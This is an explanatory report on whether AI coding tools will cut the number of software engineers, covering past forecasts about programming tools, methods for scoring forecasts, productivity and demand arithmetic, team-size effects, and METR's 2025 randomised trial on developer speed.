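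The simplest protection is to publish the rule with a date on it. It also helps to name a judge for unforeseen cases and to allow the verdict "cannot be resolved". By 2029, for example, a company might have teams of three people who direct forty coding agents. Under the rule in the table, only people count, so the agents would not change the result. If the rule didn't specify whether agents count, someone who wanted a different answer could argue that they do.

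### Earlier forecasts that tools would replace programmers

Before looking at any evidence about AI, a reader can check the base rate, which is the share of similar past forecasts that came true. People have predicted the end of programming for almost as long as there have been programmers, though several of the best-known predictions were more modest than their reputation suggests.

In 1954 most programmers wrote instructions in something close to machine code. IBM (1954) proposed FORTRAN, a system that would translate mathematical formulas into machine instructions, and expected it to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". IBM estimated that, of every dollar customers spent on solving a problem by computer, more than 25 cents paid people to code and debug, and about 25 cents paid for machine time during debugging. Less than 25 cents went on analysis and planning, and about 25 cents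 on running the finished program. Eliminating coding and debugging would therefore cut the cost by more than half.

IBM's forecast was about cost and did not predict the number of programmers. IBM did expect many more people to use its computer, because FORTRAN would reduce the training they needed. Programmers still debug, but FORTRAN did produce savings. Brooks (1986) wrote in *No Silver Bullet* that most observers credited languages of this kind with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

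Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* describes a General Electric product called G-WIZ that was supposed to remove the need for programmers by letting managers write their own programs. IBM advertised its PL/1 language with "Susie Meyers", a young woman who had never programmed before. Meanwhile, employers could not find enough programmers. A widely quoted 1967 study counted 100,000 programmers in the United States and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Firms in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

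In 1982 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. Willison (2025), in *Application development without programmers*, quotes its preface, where Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". He expected new languages to make this possible by letting users describe the result they want instead of the steps to reach it.

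Martin was right that the number of programmers per computer would fall. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, reports that annual sales of personal computers rose from just over one million in 1980 to nearly 20 million in 1990. Most of their owners never hired a programmer. Over the same decade, the number of information technology (IT) workers in the United States roughly doubled, from 781,000 to 1.5 million, although the title of Martin's book could easily lead a reader to expect a decline. The number of programmers per computer can fall while the total number of programmers rises, just as teams can shrink while total headcount grows.

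Suppliers of CASE tools, which came next, promised productivity gains of up to tenfold. Jones surveyed organisations about the tools' benefits, including a smaller development staff, and 70% found the benefits lower than expected in every area. Jones also compared projects from a database of 862 and found that tools for analysis and design typically lowered both productivity and quality, while tools that generated code improved both.

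A few organisations reported very large productivity gains. Yorkshire Water, a British utility, believed it had become six times as productive because it was delivering three times as much software in half the planned time. But a plan is a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. If the planners were too pessimistic, the sixfold figure overstates the gain.

In 1991, Ed Yourdon forecast "massive unemployment" among American programmers by the end of the decade. About ten years later, *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, an article named after the book in which he made the forecast, found "considerable shortages" of programmers instead, partly because companies had needed them to fix the year 2000 problem. But Yourdon expected foreign competition to destroy the jobs, and explicitly rejected the idea that new tools would do it. Whether his forecast counts toward a base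 rate of failed predictions therefore depends on whether the reader includes all predictions about programmers' jobs or only those about the effects of tools.

### Brooks's contrary forecast

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed large software projects at IBM, wrote in 1986 that he saw no single development in technology or management that promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. His forecast had a tenfold threshold and a 1996 deadline, though he did not say how to measure productivity. No single tool brought the industry a tenfold gain by then, so he was right on any ordinary reading.

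His argument divides the work into two parts. The "essential" part is deciding exactly what the software should do and how its pieces should fit together. The "accidental" part is expressing those decisions in a form the computer can run. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, and a new tool removes all of it, then:

gain in productivity = 1 / (1 − *a*)

A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks thought that earlier inventions such as FORTRAN had already removed most of the accidental work, so no tool that merely made programs easier to express could come close. He expected slow progress from any one source, but thought a disciplined effort on many fronts should eventually produce a tenfold gain.

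### The number of programmers after each forecast

Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) gives American figures for each decade from 1950 to 2000, which include the years around FORTRAN's introduction. It groups programmers with technicians, many of whom never wrote a program. Beckhusen's figures start in 1970 and cover all IT workers, from programmers to support staff. They are adjusted to the occupational categories of 2010, so readers can compare decades. The two sources overlap, so adding their figures would count some workers twice.

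| Year | Mathematicians and information technologists (Science and Engineering Indicators) | Technicians and programmers (Science and Engineering Indicators) | All IT workers (Beckhusen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 4,000 | 22,000 | |
| 1960 | 18,000 | 181,000 | |
| 1970 | 157,000 | 397,000 | 450,000 |
| 1980 | 317,000 | 507,000 | 781,000 |
| 1990 | 784,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2000 | 1.88 million | 700,000 | 3.4 million |
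| 2014 | | | 4.6 million |

IT workers' share of the American labour force also grew, from 0.6% in 1970 to 2.9% in 2014. Employment rose after FORTRAN, after Martin's book and after CASE.

A narrower measure shows a different trend after 2000. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, the number of full-time workers classed as "computer programmers" fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, a drop of 30%. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post on a blog about the history of programming, attributes the decline to new job categories, which moved some programmers under other titles. That probably explains only part of the decline, because the count fell year after year until 2003, as technology companies cut jobs after the dot-com crash, while a change of categories would normally cause a single drop.

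A resolution criterion about jobs has to list the occupations it covers. Someone who predicted in 2000 that the United States would soon have a quarter fewer programmers could have claimed success by 2007 under one job title, even though the wider field kept growing. By 2014 the country had 1.1 million "software developers", more than twice the number of "computer programmers".

The base rate, then, is zero declines after three waves of tools: FORTRAN and the languages like it, the languages Martin promoted, and CASE. But three cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, estimates the chance that something will happen next time from the *s* times it happened in *n* cases:

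chance = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With *s* = 0 and *n* = 3, the chance is 1 in 5, or 20%. This is a sensible starting estimate, but it is rough and would change with a different list of tools.

### Whether AI belongs with the earlier tools

The case for applying this record to AI starts with the hard part of programming, which the earlier tools left undone. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the software developer Jason Gorman argues that this hard part is "knowing exactly what to ask for", which requires turning vague and contradictory human thinking into something logically precise. He says this was true of punched cards, COBOL and Visual Basic, and is still true when people instruct a language model. Brooks had similarly argued that clients could not fully specify a modern program, even with engineers' help, until they had built and tried some versions of it.

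The sales pitch for AI also resembles earlier ones. Ensmenger and Aspray describe decades of new methods and tools that managers hoped would end their dependence on programmers, each with the promise that this time would be different. The tools that did make programming cheaper also increased demand for programs, roughly as IBM had expected of FORTRAN.

AI does things that Brooks considered almost out of reach. He thought programs could generate other programs from a description of the problem only in areas such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the task and experts already know good methods. He found it "hard even to imagine" extending this to ordinary software, which coding agents now do every day. They also build prototypes quickly enough for a client to try three in an afternoon, and Brooks recommended prototyping as a way to tackle the essential part of the work. His limit on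 productivity applies only to tools that don't help with that part.

The earlier tools also changed slowly after release. A year later, a FORTRAN compiler still could not design a payroll system. By contrast, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish has been doubling every few months, so a conclusion about what work agents leave for people may soon be out of date.

The record is also hard to interpret because computers became vastly cheaper from the 1950s to the 2000s and spread from government laboratories to most homes. The enormous demand for software that followed could have offset any job losses the tools caused. Employment rose after each wave of new tools, but nobody knows how much it would have risen without them. If it rose mainly because computers spread, the record is less reassuring now that nearly every company has them.

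On balance, the record is a good reason to distrust any forecast of fewer programmers that rests only on coding taking less work, because the work needed to write code fell sharply several times and the number of programmers kept rising. The record is a much weaker guide to what would happen if agents also learned to find out what users need and to judge whether the result is right, which no earlier tool came near doing. In Epoch AI's tests, the models were still weakest where the work called for judgment, so the record probably deserves a good deal of weight for now, though that could change quickly.

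### Scoring forecasts that give a probability

Some forecasters say how confident they are, which makes it possible to reward a cautious forecast and penalise an overconfident one. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

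Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they really think. If an analyst correctly believes an event has an 80% chance and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.20, which is worse because lower scores are better.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who rightly puts the chance of an event at 80% will score 0.64 one time in five, when the event doesn't happen. The average over dozens of forecasts is more informative, provided the forecaster can't choose which ones to count.

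### Forecasts without a probability

Executives rarely give probabilities. Scorers could treat a flat "will" as 100%, which gives a Brier score of either 0 or 1, but this is harsh on people who meant "probably". They could also treat "may" as 50%, but they would be choosing that number themselves.

A fairer method is to compare the forecast with a simple rival that anyone could have made. The simplest rival is that nothing will change. For a yes-or-no claim, such as whether a company will stop hiring engineers, the no-change forecast is that it will go on as before, and one of the two will be right. For a number, the comparison is between the sizes of the errors:

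skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the no-change forecast)

A forecast has a skill of 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does no better than assuming no change, and less than 0 if it does worse.

For Gartner's forecast, the no-change figure is 15%. If the true share turns out to be 45%, Gartner will be off by 15 percentage points and the no-change forecast by 30, so Gartner's skill will be 0.5. Gartner's forecast will have missed its threshold, but a company that relied on it will still have been better informed than one that expected no change. If the share is 30%, Gartner will be off by 30 points and the no-change forecast by 15, so Gartner's skill will be −1. At 37.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, they will be equally far off.

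A forecast about engineering jobs should have to be more accurate than both a forecast of no change and a forecast that the existing trend will continue. A no-change forecast alone is too easy to beat when the number of jobs was already growing. The United States had about 1.5 million IT workers in 1990 and 3.4 million in 2000, so a no-change forecast would have been 1.9 million too low. A forecast that the number would keep growing at its 1980s rate would have given about 2.9 million, only half a million too low.

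### Revising a forecast as evidence arrives

A reader can also assign her own probability to a forecast and revise it over time. For example, the base rate suggested about a 20% chance that the United States will employ fewer software developers in 2030 than in 2025. A reader who thinks AI affects more of the job than earlier tools did might raise that to 30%.

Suppose a careful study then finds that companies which adopted coding agents early cut more engineering jobs than similar companies that adopted them late. The reader judges this result twice as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, she doubles the odds from 30:70 to 60:70. Her probability that the claim is right rises from 30% to 60 / (60 + 70), or about 46%, so she should still think it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

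She should update only once on each piece of evidence. Three newspaper reports of the same study count as one piece of evidence. Doubling the odds a second time because of repeated coverage would raise her estimate to 63% without any new evidence.

Evidence about an earlier step between AI-written code and fewer jobs should change her forecast much less. If another large company announces that AI writes most of its code, her original 30% should barely change, because she would expect such announcements by now whether or not the number of developer jobs is going to fall.

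## How a productivity gain changes the number of engineers

A reader who learns that developers have become faster can work out what this implies for headcount, but only after deciding how much software the company will want. The link is an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

engineers needed = output ÷ output per developer

Suppose AI multiplies output per developer by *A* and the company wants the same amount of software as before. It then needs 1/*A* as many engineers, so it can cut 1 − 1/*A* of them. After a 60% cut, the size of one scenario at Meta, each remaining engineer would have to deliver 2.5 times as much. A 24% gain, a figure from Microsoft, allows a cut of at most 19% (1 − 1/1.24 ≈ 0.19). Treating that gain as room for a 24% cut overstates the possible reduction by about a quarter.

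The identity also works for one group of workers at a time. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, write it as:

*L* = *mT* / *a*

Here *L* is the number of workers in a group, such as junior software engineers, *T* is all the software work the company does, *m* is the share of that work that goes to the group, and *a* is how much work each member completes. AI can change all three quantities on the right. Cheaper software may lead the company to start more projects, which raises *T*. A senior engineer may give an AI tool the small jobs that used to go to a junior, which lowers *m* for juniors. Outsiders can usually count the workers but can't measure the other three quantities, so they can't tell from a change in headcount alone which one changed.

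### How much of the week goes on writing code

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl devised to show the limits of adding processors to a computer, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. Take an amount of software that used to fill one developer's week, with a share *f* of the week spent coding. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast, the same software takes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of a week. Output per developer is therefore multiplied by:

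*A* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes 30% of the week and AI doubles its speed, a week's work takes 0.85 of a week and output rises by 18%. If AI cuts coding time to zero, the formula reduces to Brooks's and output rises by 43%.

Combining the law with the headcount identity gives a quick check on forecasts. At fixed output, headcount can fall by *f*(1 − 1/*s*), which can't exceed *f*. A company whose engineers spend 30% of their time coding could cut 15% of them if coding became twice as fast, and 30% if it became instant. A 60% cut would require AI to take over at least 60% of the engineers' week.

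The real value of *f* is probably well below 30% at large companies. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous working week. Coding took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and other communication. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) gives 14%, but it appears to use the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. The figures probably differ because the first comes from a chart of medians and the second is an average.

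Only 8% of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited sent complete answers, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive that may have taken time from other work. But records of tool use also suggest that coding takes up a small share of developers' time. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites monitoring of 250,000 developers by the company Software.com, in which the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week.

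Other studies report higher figures, partly because they define coding more broadly. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated that writing code took 29% of their week, which is close to the 30% example but from a tiny sample. *Academia x Industry* (2026) gets 44% from a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers by counting coding, fixing bugs, testing, documentation and code review together. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a JetBrains survey in which coding took more than 60% of the time when it included work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

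| Source | Work included | Share of week | Gain in output if twice as fast | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Coding | 14% | 8% | 16% |
| *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* | Writing code | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| *Academia x Industry* | Coding, bugs, tests, documents, review | 44% | 28% | 79% |
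| JetBrains, in *Knowledge Activation* | Coding, debugging, refactoring and similar work | 60% | 43% | 150% |

The choice of definition matters more here than the speed of the AI. Under the narrow definition, even an infinitely fast tool raises productivity by 12–16%, while under the broadest, a tool that doubles speed raises it by 43%. Autocomplete fits the narrow definition, and coding agents fit the broad ones.

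Developers' reports of large time savings also make sense only if AI helps with more than coding. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, coding took 16% of developers' time, or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Yet Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* reports that 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. Either much of the saving came from other work, as Atlassian believes, or developers overestimated it.

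### When agents also test, review and plan

If AI speeds up several activities, each gets its own term. With *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on as their shares of the week, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on as their speed-ups:

*A* = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …)

In the average week that Choudhuri and colleagues report, coding takes 14% of the time, debugging 11%, system design 9% and code review 6%. If agents made all four tasks, which total 40%, twice as fast, output per developer would rise by 25%, compared with 8% from speeding up coding alone. If all four became instant, it would rise by 67%. If agents also took over security work (11%) and customer support (7%), they would cover 58% of the week, and output per developer would be 2.4 times as high. Cutting the number of engineers by 60% would require 2.5 times the output, which automating some testing and documentation as well would provide.

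These sums leave out the time people spend on the agents. If instructing them and checking their work takes a share *o* of the original week, it has to go back into the total:

*A* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s* + *o*)

In the 30% example, doubling the speed of coding saves 15% of the week. If supervising the AI takes 5% of the week, the gain in output falls from 18% to 11%, and if it takes 15%, the gain disappears. METR's researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output.

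Colleagues do some of the checking, so a study that times only the person using AI will not count that time. In the survey behind *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84% of frequent AI users said the tools had not reduced the time they spent on code review.

Amdahl's law also assumes that developers move the hours they save to whatever else needs doing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model what happens if they don't. Each stage of production combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, and the amount of human effort in later stages stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. If the work arriving at a stage grows without limit, that stage's output is multiplied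 by at most:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when 1% more work arrives. With σ at 0.25 and θ at an illustrative 0.5, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%. In the model, a given gain also has a larger effect at a later stage, because it has fewer bottlenecks left to pass through. A modest improvement in releasing software could therefore raise a company's final output more than a large improvement in writing code.

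Demirer and colleagues' data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fit this pattern. After developers had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, their commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers compared adopters with similar developers from a year earlier, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

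A headcount forecast depends heavily on which of these numbers goes into the identity. At fixed output, a 180% productivity gain would permit a 64% cut in engineers, while a 30% gain would permit a 23% cut. The 30% gain is the better guide because customers use releases, though releases vary greatly in size.

Headcount depends on the hours developers work, not on how long a task takes to finish. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, points out that generating something faster may not bring the finish date forward if it then has to wait for a scheduled review. Conversely, an agent that runs for three hours overnight may take longer than a person would but use almost none of the developer's time.

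### What happens when software becomes cheaper

So far we have assumed that the company wants the same amount of software as before. But if developers produce more, software should become cheaper, and customers may buy more of it. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose developers' wages are the only cost and competition forces companies to pass on all their savings. If output per developer is multiplied by *A*, the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level. With a constant elasticity, customers then buy *A*^*e* times as much software. Dividing this by output per developer gives the change in employment:

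employment multiplier = *A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

If *A* = 1.5, the price of software falls by a third. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) estimates about this gain per developer for a company where conditions for AI were close to ideal.

| Elasticity of demand | Software bought | Engineers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | No change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |

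Customers buy more software in every row, but to protect jobs, demand has to grow faster than output per developer. A larger productivity gain makes the rise or fall in employment larger. With *A* at 2.5, employment would fall by 37% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 58% at 1.5. Faster progress in AI is therefore no reason by itself to expect fewer engineers, as long as the work still needs them.

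### How demand changed in older industries

The economist James Bessen used this reasoning to explain why automation added jobs in some industries for decades and then removed them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), he reports that output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. The industry therefore needed more than three times as many workers. Later productivity gains reduced employment, and jobs in cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

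Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth was expensive, a family might buy one set of clothes. As the price fell, it could afford a second set, and then curtains. Eventually most families had nearly all the cloth they wanted, so a further price cut sold little more. His rough estimates show elasticity falling in all three industries he studied:

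| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The estimates depend on an assumed shape for the demand curve. That curve fits the historical data very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flexible curve can usually fit a few long, smooth trends. The broad pattern is more reliable than the precise figures.

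Bessen limited his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2019, because AI might eventually saturate markets or replace people completely. If AI replaced engineers completely, the formula would no longer hold, because selling more software would create no jobs for them. Bessen thought complete replacement had been rare, since he found that automation largely explained the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operators.

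### What is known about demand for software

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the elasticity for software development as a whole. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheaper development makes new uses worthwhile, but leaves open whether total demand will grow more than proportionally. *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data* (2006) describes how to estimate demand for software sold online, but research on the prices of individual products is a poor substitute. When one program becomes cheaper, some of its new buyers come from competing programs, so its elasticity can be high even if people buy little more software overall.

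*Why hasn't AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026), from Bessen's research group at Boston University (TPRI), reports that American software output grew faster than output per developer. By the headcount identity, this is the same as saying that the number of developers rose. An elasticity above 1 would produce this result, but so would anything else that raised demand, such as a growing economy.

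If other causes of growth could be ruled out, a rise in total software spending after a price cut would show that the elasticity of demand is above 1. The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software* (2023) concludes that official statistics have understated how fast business software prices fall, which would distort any estimate of that elasticity. Suppose lower prices cause spending to rise by 20%. The implied elasticity is 1.8 if prices fell by the recorded 20%, but 1.4 if they actually fell by 40%, so the error changes the size of the estimate but leaves it above 1.

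The evidence from consumer apps counts against elastic demand. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Demand for software made for a single company could respond quite differently, because such software often replaces a spreadsheet or a manual process and doesn't compete for anyone's spare time.

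In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026) describes his 50-person consulting firm, which had never found it worthwhile to employ a conventional software developer. When AI made it possible for one developer to do what he thought would once have taken three, the firm hired one in January 2026 and another in April. The example illustrates how elastic demand could work, but it doesn't show how common it is, because it covers a single firm whose chief executive sells data and AI services.

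An elasticity above 1 is plausible for business software and doubtful for consumer apps. Companies still have many small jobs that were never worth a developer's salary, which suggests that business software is an early market in Bessen's sense. But this judgment rests mostly on reasoning and anecdotes, and the forecast would reverse if the elasticity were 0.8 rather than 1.2.

### When the simple assumptions fail

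Software companies may not pass on all their savings, since customers often find it expensive to switch to a competitor. If companies pass on a fraction *k*, defined so that the price is multiplied by *A*^(−*k*), the employment multiplier becomes *A*^(*ke* − 1). With *k* at one half, *A* at 1.5 and an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls by 10%, instead of rising by 22% as it would with full pass-through. At that *k*, employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds 2. Full pass-through is a better assumption for a bank or retailer that writes software for itself, because the manager who orders a project also benefits from its lower cost.

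Besides developers' wages, companies also pay for computing, sales, support and offices. If developers' wages are half the cost and the other costs stay the same, a 50% gain in output per developer lowers the price by only 17%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 31% more software, and employment falls by 12%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 for companies to keep every engineer. Both corrections make job growth harder to achieve than the simple formula implies, and higher wages would do the same if companies had to compete for engineers.

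Customers might also use coding agents to make more software without employing professionals, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) discusses. An accountant who asks an agent for a small invoicing program gets new software without adding to the demand for engineers, though the accountant may need one if the program breaks. The paper cites research that found weaker demand for the kinds of freelance work that are easiest to automate, but notes that some of this work may have gone to other suppliers.

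The formula compares two points in time and leaves out the years between them. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 companies that could buy GitHub Copilot from January 2023. Companies whose routine contract review with GitHub came earlier were more likely to adopt Copilot early. The review dates were set before Copilot for businesses existed, so they were unrelated to the companies' hiring plans. A year after the review, companies hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than companies still waiting for theirs. Among those that adopted Copilot because of the review, the estimated fall in quarterly hiring was 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

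Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in technical headcount over that year because the fall in hiring was small relative to the workforce. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring meant 16 fewer people in a year, or 2% of the total. A company that avoids layoffs can shrink only as fast as people leave. If 8% of engineers left each year and the company replaced none of them, a 19% cut would take about two and a half years. Raymond and Dillon could not measure the productivity gain itself, so the fall in hiring may partly reflect what managers expected AI to do.

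### The AI bill against the wages saved

AI tools add a cost of their own. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an average of $13 per developer per active day for Claude Code, or $150–250 a month, and puts heavy use of agents at $500–2,000 a month. If a developer costs *w* a month and the AI costs *b*, a company with fixed output saves money only if:

*A* > 1 + *b*/*w*

If an engineer costs an employer $15,000 a month (a round figure for illustration), a $200 monthly AI bill pays for itself with a productivity gain of 1.3%, and a $2,000 bill with a gain of 13%. If the engineer costs $3,000 a month, the $2,000 bill requires a gain of 67%. Heavy use of agents is therefore easiest to justify where wages are high.

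The AI bill can also offset much of the saving from a smaller team. If a 25% gain lets eight engineers do the work of ten, the company saves $30,000 a month in wages. If AI costs $2,000 a month per engineer, the remaining eight cost $16,000, over half the saving. A company that runs many agents for each developer could spend much more, and would then have to compare hiring another engineer with running more agents.

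### Why small teams can work better, and what stops them shrinking

In a team of *n* people, each person has *n* − 1 colleagues. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of communication paths is:

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Ten people have 45 communication paths and four people have 6. If every pair spent half an hour a week keeping each other informed, each member of the larger team would lose four and a half hours and each member of the smaller one an hour and a half. Cutting the team from ten to four would therefore give each remaining person about 8% more time for other work, on top of any gain from AI. The formula overstates the coordination needed in well-run large teams, where most pairs rarely need to talk. Still, Collie suspects that large software companies may gain more from easier coordination than from lower payrolls.

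Some work, such as being on call in case software fails at night, doesn't shrink when people write less code. If one person is on call each week, each member of a ten-person team is on call about five weeks a year, and each member of a four-person team 13 weeks. If a company limits each engineer to one week in six, every team needs at least six people unless it shares the duty with another team. A 2.5-fold productivity gain would let four people do the ordinary work of ten, but this limit would keep the team at six, a 40% cut.

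Specialist knowledge has a similar effect. If only one engineer understands the payment system and is away 10% of the time, the company lacks an expert for about five weeks a year. With two experts whose absences are independent, both are away only 1% of the time. AI may make absences easier to cover by helping another engineer understand an unfamiliar system in an emergency, and agents may handle some night-time alerts themselves. How far a company relies on AI for this depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

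### When teams get smaller but more numerous

The number of teams is headcount divided by average team size, so it rises whenever team size falls by a larger percentage than headcount. Take a company with 120 engineers in twelve teams of ten. AI raises output per developer by 50%, and the company reorganises into teams of six. If its headcount follows the simple demand formula, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Engineers | Teams of six |
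|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 16 |
| 1 | 120 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 147 | 24 |

The company ends up with more teams in every case, including the one where 22 engineers lose their jobs. A company's announcement that it has created many new small teams is therefore weak evidence that its engineers will keep their jobs.

Demirer regards smaller teams as an obvious first step. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer suggests companies then move people to the later stages where work piles up, or keep all their developers and set up more teams for more projects. More teams make sense when a company has a backlog of largely independent projects, such as separate tools for different departments. They work less well on a single product whose parts all depend on one another, because developers who used to talk within one team now have to talk across teams.

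More teams also need more product managers, who decide what to build. If every team has its own, going from 12 teams to 24 doubles the number the company needs, even though it has only 27 more engineers. A company that can't find enough of them may have to keep its teams larger or give engineers more say in what to build.

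## Randomised experiments on developer speed

Randomised trials have given very different estimates of how AI affects developers' speed. Early trials found large gains, but in 2025 METR found that AI made experienced developers slower. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, so many developers avoided working without AI that it considered the new result unreliable.

### METR's 2025 trial

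*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* covers 246 tasks completed by 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split anything large into tasks of two hours or less. Developers then forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI or make AI look productive by splitting one piece of work into three.

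METR allowed AI on 136 tasks and banned it on 110. With AI allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

METR defined the effect of AI as:

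*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI banned) − 1

A negative *S* means developers took less time with AI. An *S* of −50% would mean AI halved the time, and +100% would mean AI doubled it.

The raw averages gave an *S* of +34%. But the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, so METR corrected for difficulty with a regression. In simplified form:

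log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast time without AI)

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *S* is *e*^*b* − 1. The corrected estimate was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The interval barely excludes zero, and the 2% slowdown at its lower end would hardly matter.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes with it, thought afterwards that they had needed 48, and actually needed 71. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and they expected even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

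### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism about AI, which helps to explain why the developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. AI use was optional, so any developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it.

Another factor was how well the developers knew their projects. They slowed down more on the kinds of tasks they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer, who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours. Another said an AI agent could not beat him in the specialised part of the code he maintained.

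The projects' size and the amount of undocumented knowledge they required also seem to have limited the AI's performance. For example, a developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older versions of the software depend on it, but the model doesn't have that information.

The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and some spent a long time testing or repairing a change before giving up on it. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They spent 4% waiting for the AI, so an instant model would have reduced the slowdown to roughly 14%.

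These explanations are tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to give precise results for subgroups. METR had stronger evidence against some other causes. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Cheating was also unlikely to explain the slowdown, since it appeared in only three of 54 recordings.

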